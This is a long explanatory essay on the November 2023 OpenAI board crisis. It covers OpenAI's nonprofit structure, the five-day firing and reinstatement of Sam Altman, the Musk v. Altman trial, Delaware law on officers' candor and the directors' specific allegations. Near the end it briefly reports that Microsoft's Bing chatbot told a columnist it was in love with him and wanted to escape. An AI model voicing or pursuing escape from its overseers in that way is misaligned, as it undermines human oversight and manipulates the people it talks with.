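# What the November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis Shows About Whether the Board Could Constrain Its CEO

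## The board, the company and the five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Over the next four days the board appointed two interim chief executives in turn, and nearly all of the staff threatened to leave. On the night of Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

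OpenAI's directors ran a charity that controlled the company, and they answered to no shareholders. The founders had set up this structure so that the directors could put the charity's mission ahead of commercial interests. In November 2023 the directors used their strongest power by firing the CEO, Sam Altman, but they reversed the decision within five days. Two separate disputes have followed. One is over whether Altman told the board, truthfully and without being asked, what it needed to know to oversee the company. The other is over whether the board could have checked his commercial decisions at all, however candid he was.

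### A charity in control of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders had decided they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers. Musk wanted control, the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026).

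In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit arm, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could earn a return up to a multiple they negotiated in advance. For first-round investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

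The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first legal duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a published statement of principles. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and the paperwork opened with large purple boxes stating this. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company at any one time. Those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts.

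By 2023 OpenAI's structure had more layers. At the top was a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors made up the nonprofit board. The charity owned and controlled a for-profit company, which controlled the capped-profit business, OpenAI Global, LLC. A holding company belonging to employees and investors owned most of OpenAI Global, and Microsoft owned a minority stake. So the people with most of the money at risk had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit board. Fortune (2023) pointed out during the crisis that OpenAI's investors, unlike shareholders of an ordinary company, could not vote out directors whose decisions they disliked.

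OpenAI's business had meanwhile changed a great deal. In 2019 it had around 100 employees and said it worked exclusively on new AI technologies, "not commercial products". It released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later it had about 770 employees and expected about $1 billion in revenue, and investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft had put in $13 billion since 2019, most of it through a $10 billion deal in 2023. Musk later contended that this deal removed the profit caps, but the trial of his lawsuit ended without a ruling on the point. Governance experts who spoke to Fortune (2023) that week disagreed about whether the nonprofit structure could ever have worked. One of them, Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University, thought it was sensible for OpenAI's strategy but suspected that the pressure to make money from the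 technology had become too great.

### Six directors and four votes

The board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown.

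The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman left in January. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Shivon Zilis resigned on 23 March, and the former Republican congressman Will Hurd left on 13 July to concentrate on his presidential campaign. Loeber could give no reason for Zilis's resignation, but a text message that OpenAI's side put in evidence in 2026 does. On 25 February, Zilis told a friend that she had to resign from the board and that "E's effort has become well known". "E" was Musk, the father of her children, who was starting a rival AI company. The board had filled none of the three seats by November.

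These departures reduced the number of votes needed to remove a director. OpenAI's bylaws, in force since January 2016, allowed a majority of the directors to remove any director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning. On a board of nine, a majority was five. It fell to four after Hoffman and Zilis left, and stayed at four when Hurd's exit reduced the board to six. Without votes from Altman and Brockman, all four other directors had to agree, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever, who worked under Altman. On the January board, the same four people would have been one vote short.

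### From the signing to the new board

The paperwork came first. On Thursday 16 November the directors signed a document for Altman's removal, and Altman knew nothing of it.

The directors told Altman he was fired at about noon in California on Friday 17 November, on a video call he joined from Las Vegas, where he was attending the Grand Prix. He had between five and ten minutes' notice before the decision took effect. In 2026 Altman testified, according to Lopatto's courtroom report for The Verge, that he was completely shocked and warned the directors that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. He told them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it." They replied that it was too late to stop it. Within half an hour Sutskever had called Brockman to tell him what had happened, and Brockman lost his own board seat.

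OpenAI published the announcement on its website that afternoon. After "a deliberative review process", OpenAI (2023) wrote, the board had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for the directors to do their job. They had lost confidence in him as the company's leader. The directors gave no example of a false or missing statement, and they named no product, deal or safety decision. They accused him of hindering their oversight, rather than of bad judgement or financial wrongdoing.

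Much of the rest of the text was about OpenAI's structure. The board called OpenAI, Inc. "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" and restated its responsibility to advance the mission. It also wrote that a majority of the board was independent. That was true of the four remaining directors, three of whom did not work at OpenAI, but the day before, three of the six directors had worked there.

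Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive. The board planned for Brockman to give up the chairmanship but keep his job at the company, reporting to her. A few hours later, he wrote to employees, "Based on today's news, I quit," in a note that Fortune (2023) published the same day. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

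On Saturday 18 November the directors were already discussing Altman's return. They agreed in principle to resign and let him come back, but a deadline passed without a deal. On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Those talks also failed, and the board replaced Murati, who had been interim chief executive for about two days, with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming company Twitch. Toner announced the appointment to staff on Slack. Shear said he would begin an investigation into the firing.

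By Monday 20 November, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in Altman's removal. Few observers could tell who would be running the company by the end of the week. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, reported that morning that Altman and Brockman now worked for Microsoft and that Shear was leading OpenAI, adding "temporarily?" in brackets.

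The agreement to reinstate Altman came the next day. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) dates it to Tuesday 21 November, while other accounts give the 22nd. The news broke late in the evening in California, when it was already the 22nd further east.

Under the agreement, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a new three-member board. The economist Larry Summers joined him, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which for the time being included no OpenAI employees. Altman also accepted an investigation into his conduct.

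Altman and Taylor gave further details in messages to staff soon afterwards. Murati would return as chief technology officer. Microsoft, which had received little notice of the firing, would send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman wrote that he held "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and thanked the departing directors. Taylor promised that an independent committee of the board would oversee a review of what had happened. On 8 December he announced that the committee consisted of himself and Summers, and that it had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review.

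### How the evidence became public

For some months, outsiders had little information besides the announcement and press reports that relied heavily on unnamed people. The directors said almost nothing. When Toner stepped down, she wrote on X that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", but she did not say what had motivated them. Robison (2023), covering her departure for Fortune, noted that her farewell did not mention Altman by name.

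OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's conclusions in March 2024, and Toner gave her first detailed account in an interview that May. Each side chose what to say and when, and nobody was entitled to demand the documents until Elon Musk, who had left the board more than five years before the firing, sued OpenAI.

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued, first in California state court in February and then in federal court on 5 August. In *Musk v. Altman*, he claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a vehicle for private profit and that Microsoft had helped them. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported creating a for-profit arm, that he had given his money without conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he had launched about a year and a half before suing.

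Musk's lawyers raised the firing, which was not the subject of the suit, to try to show that Altman could not be trusted. Their lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the episode called into question Altman's integrity and his commitment to the mission. This made the 2023 directors important witnesses. During 2025 the lawyers took depositions, sworn questioning outside court that both sides can later use at trial. In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence. They included partial depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, according to techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*.

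The trial opened in Oakland, California, with jury selection on 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, former directors told the court that they had removed Altman over a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, and Molo asked Altman whether he had a history of deceiving people in business.

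Musk's side had a strong incentive to find the evidence most damaging to Altman, and its choice of exhibits reflects that. But OpenAI's lawyers could question the same witnesses and submit their own exhibits, which included the employees' letter and the text messages that Murati and Nadella exchanged during the five days.

### What the verdict decided

Musk's lawsuit originally contained 26 claims. Shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) told the court that four remained against it: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. The jury considered only the last two. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. Breach of charitable trust is, roughly, using a charity's assets for a purpose other than the one donors gave them for.

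On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they decided the case on the first question on the verdict form, which was about timing. The law gave Musk three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the three years had started long before, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or that he at least did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to throw the case out on this ground, because she regarded the starting date as a question of fact for the jury. The jury's verdict was only advisory,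 but she adopted it at once, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it. The claim against Microsoft also failed on timing.

The jury answered only the questions about the time limit, as the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows, so it neither cleared Altman nor found against him. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, claimed too much when he called the verdict "a substantive one" and told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Molo was right that there was no finding on breach of charitable trust, but his confidence that he would have won on it is only a lawyer's opinion of his own case. A verdict on the merits would not have settled the argument about the firing either, because the jurors were asked what had become of a charity's assets, not whether its chief executive had been candid with the directors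 in 2023.

Musk announced within a day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his post on X, which said the judge and jury had ruled only on "a calendar technicality". He would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could consider what Altman and Brockman did with the charity.

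## What counts as constraining a CEO, and how to weigh the witnesses

A board constrains a chief executive when its checks change what he does, or would change it if he and the board disagreed. Dismissal is the most visible and rarest check. Most of a board's influence, if it has any, lies in ordinary decisions that leave little trace. To have such influence, OpenAI's nonprofit board needed legal authority to decide, information on which to base its decisions, the ability to carry them out without having them reversed, and a visible effect on the CEO's conduct.

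### Four conditions

Authority is the easiest to establish, because statutes and bylaws record it. A board observer like the one Microsoft gained after the crisis may read every board paper and argue well, but cannot vote.

A board's authority is of little use without information. A board that can veto any product launch cannot stop one it learns about from the news. Directors of Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, had a long conflict with their chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, the Delaware judge, Laster (2026), found that they learned of new property purchases when the public did. He thought fear of rival bidders probably explained the timing, but directors kept uninformed for an innocent reason are just as unable to object.

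Market Basket also shows that a board can fire a CEO and then fail to keep him out. In June 2014 an earlier board fired Demoulas for refusing to give it information or meet its members. Employees walked out, customers stayed away, and all the stores eventually closed. By August Demoulas and his sisters had agreed to buy out the relatives behind the firing for $1.6 billion, and he went back to his job. The board had the votes to dismiss him but could not run the company without him. In 2025 a different board removed him again, and he had not returned by the time Laster upheld the decision in April 2026.

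The hardest case to judge is a CEO who never clashes with his board. The directors may be constraining him because he drops plans he knows they would reject, or they may approve whatever he brings. The voting record is the same either way, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a plan he changed before it reached the board or a safeguard he added because a director would ask about it. Demoulas testified that he could not think of anything he wanted to do that his earlier, friendly directors had voted against. Laster had other evidence, which showed that the company's lender had constrained Demoulas when the board had not. The directors received annual budgets in 2019, 2020 and 2021 because the loan documents required them, and Demoulas stopped supplying them as soon as the company repaid the loan.

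### Candor is a separate matter

Candor, in the sense of telling directors what they need to know without being asked, helps with only one of the four conditions, information, and directors can also get information from other people. A candid CEO could describe every deal in advance and still go unchecked if directors dared not object because the staff would leave with him. Demoulas kept his directors short of information and still lost his job in 2025. So proof that Altman misled OpenAI's board, or that he was honest with it, would not show whether the board could have stopped him.

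Candor can fail in three ways, and each needs different proof. A false statement is the simplest to prove, since it takes only the statement and the contrary fact. In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014), a director of a software company emailed the CEO to ask whether the company's lawyer could attend a board meeting to discuss a share redemption. The director later admitted that this reason was false and that the lawyer was needed to carry out the CEO's dismissal. Intent matters when judging someone's honesty, but a mistaken statement can leave a board as badly informed as a lie.

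A half-truth is accurate but misleads by what it omits. In a 2010 Delaware case, a company told shareholders that its managers had held no "negotiations" over pay with a prospective buyer, though they had discussed at length the share packages managers could typically expect. Proving a half-truth requires the exact words, because a witness's paraphrase may drop the qualification that made the statement defensible.

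The most common complaint against chief executives is that they did not tell the board something. It is also the most open to dispute, because no CEO tells directors everything. The accuser has to show that the missing fact mattered, that the CEO knew it, and that the directors had not already learned it from someone else.

### What Delaware law expects

OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's corporate statute does not say what officers must report to a board. The legal scholar Jennifer O'Hare found that the few relevant court decisions had not settled the question, though judges have since answered part of it. She proposed that public companies adopt bylaws requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to inform the board.

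*City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (Valihura, 2020) concerned a CEO who was negotiating his company's merger. The shareholders who sued alleged that an investor on the other side had shown him a pay proposal worth more than $140 million over three years, compared with about $24 million in his existing job, and that he did not tell his board. He argued that the directors already knew he would run the larger company and earn more, and that the proposal was not binding. The Delaware Supreme Court held that he still had to disclose it. Officers and directors owe the board a duty of candor, and a fact is material if it is "relevant and of a magnitude to be important to directors" in making their decisions.

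That case concerned a personal conflict of interest, where the duty is clearest. The court in *In re McDonald's Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) took a broader view, holding that officers who run a business full time must deal with the problems they find or report them upward. Neither judgment lists what a technology company's CEO must mention before a release, but they do supply a test for each alleged omission at OpenAI, which is whether the fact was important to a decision the directors had to make.

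The law is much more definite about removal. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who do, and a majority vote at a properly constituted meeting is normally enough for it to act. Officers serve on terms that the bylaws or the board set. If a dismissed CEO sues, the business judgment rule protects directors who have no personal stake, unless he can prove that they acted in bad faith or without due care. Directors can dismiss a CEO despite good results. Laster accepted that Demoulas ran the shops well and held that directors could also weigh his resistance to oversight. Directors also use their own judgement about how much to investigate before acting.

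Directors need not warn a CEO that they will discuss his dismissal at a regular meeting, as Jacobs confirmed. The law firm Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* explains that this silence is acceptable, but that a false statement or a misleading partial disclosure may allow a court to undo the decision. Special meetings have stricter notice rules. Directors about to fire a CEO therefore owe him less candor under the law than he owes them.

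Most of this applies to charities as well. Before WilmerHale had reported, the law firm Foley & Lardner noted that Delaware courts measure nonprofit directors' duties by standards developed for ordinary companies, but doubted that those duties let OpenAI's directors put the interests of humanity ahead of investors and employees altogether. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) also leaves open whether destroying the company could have been consistent with the board's mission. The directors' power to fire Altman was legally more secure than any plan to let the business collapse afterwards, and the law could not make employees stay.

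### Three readings of the crisis

One reading is that OpenAI's checks worked until the directors used them badly. Foley & Lardner criticised the directors for dismissing Altman suddenly, showing little sign of having taken outside advice, and having no plan for the reaction. Bad legal advice was blamed in some testimony at the 2026 trial, but the experts who spoke to Atkins (2026) for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* thought poor governance was the more likely cause. If this reading is right, the record before November 2023 should contain decisions that Altman changed because of the board, and a better-prepared board should have been able to keep him out.

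Market Basket gives the idea some support. Before removing Demoulas in 2025, the directors gave him a written list of their concerns, waited months for a response, hired lawyers and public relations advisers, and suspended him along with his top deputies. The comparison is limited because those directors had the backing of his sisters, who held a majority of the votes, and because none of the richest companies in the world had offered the grocery's staff jobs.

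The opposing view is that the checks existed only on paper. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a *Harvard Law Review* chapter, makes the fullest argument for it. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" to describe how market pressure gradually weakens a company's social commitments. Hart and Zingales had shareholders and takeover bids in mind. OpenAI's investors had no vote, but its employees held equity and the company depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders". They had a large share in future profits and could withhold something OpenAI could not replace, so they did not need votes to reinstate Altman. If this account is right, careful preparation by the board would at best have delayed his return, and later boards would also give way whenever a decision threatened enough money.

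But the argument generalizes from one dismissal at an unusual moment. Foley & Lardner judged that Altman's power was at its peak then, because the employees' share sale was still pending. A walkout over a popular CEO also doesn't show that the same people would have resigned over a three-month product delay.

A third reading is that the directors fell out with Altman over how he managed people and dealt with the board, and that no safety check was tested. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) calls the outcome "a victory of the capitalists over the catastrophists", but only to the extent that the dispute was about AI's existential risks, and on this reading it was not. If so, the record should contain complaints about honesty and management, but no particular launch that the directors tried to stop and Altman pushed through. The reversal would then show that the board could not replace its CEO, but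 not whether it could have held back a model. Management and safety disputes can overlap, because a CEO who misinforms directors about safety procedures creates a management problem and also disables a safety check.

The right remedy depends on which reading is correct. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes a law requiring AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board, which could give directors clearer authority and better information. But if the checks failed because staff and investors could overrule the board, they could overrule a new committee too.

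### Weighing the witnesses

Nearly everyone with first-hand knowledge of the crisis has something to defend. The former directors are defending their decision, Altman his reputation and job, OpenAI and Microsoft the business they were protecting in court, and Musk his rival company. These interests are a reason to look for support elsewhere, but they don't make a witness's statements false. Testimony counts for more when it goes against the witness's interests. For example, Laster found one of Demoulas's allies persuasive on the disputed requests for information because the ally admitted that many of the directors' complaints were old.

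An oath helps because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers can test the answers, but it doesn't prevent memory from fading. Laster observed that people's recollections change as they remember, and that accounts often diverge once a lawsuit has begun. An email or note from the time is usually a better guide to what someone knew or said, though the person who wrote it may have had interests to protect. Market Basket's minutes recorded no requests for budgets, but Laster gave that limited weight because the CEO's personal lawyer had generally drafted the minutes and testified to protecting management. An allegation in a lawsuit is weaker evidence than sworn testimony or a document from the time. In the merger case, the judges assumed the shareholders' claims were true to decide whether the suit could proceed, and said expressly that they had made no finding.

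First-hand knowledge also matters, though how much depends on the question. Demoulas objected that the directors had suspended him on hearsay, and Laster replied that the rules of evidence do not apply in business. A board may reasonably lose confidence in a CEO because of reports that do not prove he did what they describe. It is therefore easier to conclude that OpenAI's directors had grounds to distrust Altman than that he deceived them.

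Several reports are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) describes the directors at Market Basket as having two independent sources for rumours of a walkout. One was the CEO's nephew, whose mother was in dispute with the CEO.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether witnesses are independent. Suppose the odds that a CEO misled his board about some matter start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. A colleague then reports that he did, and her report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. That triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A second report of equal strength, from someone who saw the events separately, triples them again to 9 to 4, or about 69 per cent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the probability stays at about 43 per cent, however many people pass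 the story on.

A witness's interest in the outcome lowers the probability that the accusation is true in a different way. Suppose the second witness did see the events but dislikes the CEO, and would make the accusation 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. Her report multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which brings them to 4.5 to 4, or about 53 per cent. Many real reports corroborate some claims but not others. A director who recalls what an executive told her about the CEO is a second witness to that conversation, but not to anything that only the executive saw the CEO do.

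## What the directors say they were not told

Most of the public detail about the charge that Altman was not candid comes from two of the independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said little for six months after leaving the board. In May 2024 they published an essay in *The Economist*, and two days later a podcast released an interview in which Toner gave examples. In May 2026 the jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched their video depositions, Toner's on the 6th and McCauley's on the 7th.

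Toner and McCauley (2024) argued mainly for regulating AI companies in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also wrote that long-standing patterns in Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of important decisions and of internal safety procedures. A more candid chief executive would have removed their complaint about Altman, but the pressure to make money would have remained.

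Toner was more specific in the TED AI Show interview, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. Her examples were the launch of ChatGPT, his ownership of an investment fund, the company's safety procedures, and his reaction to a paper she had co-written. In March 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey added details in an excerpt from her book about OpenAI, drawing on insiders' accounts.

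Toner testified that the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also mentioned complaints from two senior managers and Altman's "manipulation of board processes", according to the trial report excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley described "repeated crisis events" that she attributed to Altman's conduct. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she testified, according to Piedmont Exedra.

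Toner said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one episode, and that the directors lost faith in him because the explanations piled up. That pattern may justify a loss of confidence, but outsiders can hardly test it except by examining each episode. Its strength as proof of deceit depends on how well supported the episodes are and on whether Toner and McCauley are independent witnesses. They attended many of the same meetings and wrote their essay together.

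### The general replies

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, first asked whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered, "I believe so." When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, Bloomberg Government reported. Molo spent more than ten minutes on such people, until the judge wanted him to move on. The accusations were evidence of Altman's reputation, but they did not help establish what he had told the board about any particular matter.

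Altman said of his dealings with the old directors, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings." This suggests that he did not mean to mislead them, but it does not show that they were well informed. According to Lopatto, he also testified that when the directors fired him, they would say only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain further. If so, he had no chance to answer specific allegations before he lost his job.

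Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board under the agreement to reinstate Altman, replied in The Economist that they did not accept the two former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They cited the WilmerHale review, which they had commissioned, and said that in six months of almost daily contact with the company they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also said they regretted that Toner kept returning to questions the review had examined.

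Taylor and Summers had not been Altman's colleagues during the disputed events, and they pointed out that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. But their good experience of Altman began after he had been fired over candor and reinstated. A chief executive in that position has strong reasons to keep new directors informed, so his openness in 2024 is weak evidence of what he told their predecessors in 2022. The release of ChatGPT was also the only disputed episode they discussed in any detail.

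Toner overstated at least one point in the interview. She said Altman had been fired from his previous job running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, but Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, had told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'". Graham said the incubator's leaders wanted Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI, and would have been happy for him to stay. Toner knew of that episode only from press reports, so her account of it is less reliable than her account of what she was told as a director.

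### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Toner said in the interview that nobody had told the board in advance: "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that, in her deposition, she said she had seen screenshots there and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She had concluded from such experiences that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee the company.

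Press accounts of Toner's deposition differ on how she learned of the release. In the one Slashdot excerpted, she first heard of it after an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. Daily Journal, like Robertson and her colleagues, reports that Toner learned of it from social media. In neither version did Altman tell her beforehand.

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors and almost certainly knew about the launch, so the complaint that the board was not told applies only to the directors from outside the company. Shivon Zilis, one of the six outside directors at the start of 2023, supported Toner at the trial. She said that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about such a large event happening without any communication, and that this was the first concern about Altman she ever raised internally.

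Zilis is not a neutral witness. She is the mother of several of Musk's children, his lawyers represented her, and some of her answers in court differed from those in her deposition. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy remarked sarcastically that Zilis's "long-lost memories" had come back. But Zilis was on the board at the time and knew firsthand whether anyone had told her. Taylor and Summers, who had every reason to correct Toner if she was wrong, did not dispute that the directors had no notice. This allegation is the best supported of all. It is an allegation of omission, and neither Toner nor Zilis has accused Altman of saying anything false about the launch.

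Taylor and Summers argued instead that ChatGPT's launch looked minor at the time. They wrote that OpenAI released it as a research project to learn how useful its models were in conversation. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. On their account, the company had put a new interface on existing technology, and few people there foresaw what would follow.

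This is a good defence under the Delaware test of importance to the directors' decisions, because Altman had to judge ChatGPT's importance in November 2022, before it was obvious. But the directors' job was to put a charity's mission ahead of commercial interests, and offering a chatbot to the general public is a different step from supplying a model to software developers. Toner evidently thought so by October 2023. Her paper, written with a year's hindsight, contrasted the launch with the decision of a rival, Anthropic, to hold back its own technology.

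With advance notice, the outside directors could have asked to delay the release, and their six of nine votes would have been enough to insist on a delay. They probably would not have done either. In press accounts of their testimony, neither Toner nor Zilis said she would have tried to stop the release, and a board told to expect a small research project would have had little reason to.

If Zilis is right, the outside directors protested strongly afterwards. Toner said they also worked on structures and processes to improve the information the board received. Yet by her account, they still could not rely on Altman's word in the autumn of 2023. The protest apparently had no lasting effect on his conduct, or none that satisfied them.

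### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young companies that use AI. Toner said Altman did not tell the board he owned the fund, although he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a 2025 summary of Hagey's account, the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million fund, which meant OpenAI's investors would receive none of its profits.

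Altman answered at the trial that he had never received any money from the fund. He said he had temporarily been its general partner, the party that legally controls an investment fund, because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and anyone else in the role would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He also said that he recused himself from transactions between companies in which he had an interest and left those decisions to the companies' boards.

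Altman's answer and Toner's complaint can both be true. A general partner can control a fund without profiting from it, and a tax arrangement can be sensible even if nobody told the directors about it. Altman's ownership is not in dispute, but whether the board knew about it is unresolved. In Lopatto's account of his testimony, Altman did not say he had told the board. The evidence that the board did not know is the directors' word. Toner is the only director to have made the claim publicly under her own name, though Hagey's sources described several directors as surprised.

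If Altman never mentioned his position, that was an omission. Toner's remark about his claims of independence suggests he also told a half-truth, but she would need his exact words to establish that. A statement that he held no equity in OpenAI would have been accurate about his direct holdings, and control of the Startup Fund is not a share in OpenAI. A claim to have no financial interest at all would have been harder to defend, whatever the arrangement with the fund, because he confirmed at the trial that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator.

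A general partner influences which start-ups receive money even if he takes no profit, so the position was a possible conflict of interest. Altman offered recusal as his safeguard, but it only works if the other directors know which transactions he should stay out of.

If the directors had known about the fund, they could have asked for a different legal owner or a written promise that Altman would take no profits, at little cost to the business. Knowing about it would not have given them any more say over OpenAI's products.

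The proposed deal with Helion Energy, a nuclear energy start-up, is a useful comparison because Altman and Brockman told the board they had both invested in the company. Zilis objected anyway, and testified that the idea "felt super out of left field" because Helion's technology was still speculative. But she was one member of a large board, and her objection shows only that disclosure let a director question the deal on its merits.

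### Three features of GPT-4

Toner's most serious charge about safety was that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information on several occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety procedures. She said this made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well the procedures worked or what needed to change.

One of these procedures was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. It had no connection with the board of directors. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one had to be reviewed before its first release or its use in another product. Microsoft dates the process to 2021 and lists GPT-4 among the models reviewed.

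Hagey gave the example that Toner had left out. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one.

If this is accurate, Altman made a false statement. Records of what he told the directors and what the DSB had approved would prove it. Both may well exist, but *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* quotes neither. Nor does *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's account by Zvi, a blogger who thinks Altman deserved to be fired. Other directors presumably heard what Altman said and could confirm it, but the discovery that two approvals were missing is attributed to Toner alone. A separate allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, came from Murati.

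Even if Altman's statement was false, he may not have been lying. He may have relied on a colleague who was mistaken, or taken approval of one feature for approval of all three. Toner's wording is consistent with this. In the interview she accused him of outright lying "in some cases", but described what he had told the directors about safety procedures as "inaccurate information". Altman does not appear to have answered the allegation about the three features at the trial, since neither Lopatto nor Bloomberg Government reported a reply.

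The approvals mattered more as information for the board than as a guarantee of safety. Toner had a low opinion of the DSB's methods, which she testified had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She also testified that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. But part-time directors cannot examine a model themselves, so they have to rely on someone who has. When they are told that the reviewers are satisfied, they lose the most obvious reason to ask further questions.

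This episode comes closest to showing that bad information kept the board from making a commercial decision. If the directors had known that two of three controversial features lacked approval, they could have asked OpenAI to hold those two back until the review was complete. That would have delayed parts of one product for perhaps a few weeks, a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive.

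However, Toner eventually learned the truth, and neither summary of Hagey's account mentions any attempt by the directors to delay or withdraw the features. It may have been too late by then. If it was not, the directors had the authority and the information to act but let the features go ahead. Knowing when Toner found out would help show which is true, but neither summary gives the date.

### The test in India

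Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval, and that Altman had not told the directors about it. The evidence about the test itself has changed several times.

In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot for its Bing search engine told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India had apparently used the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

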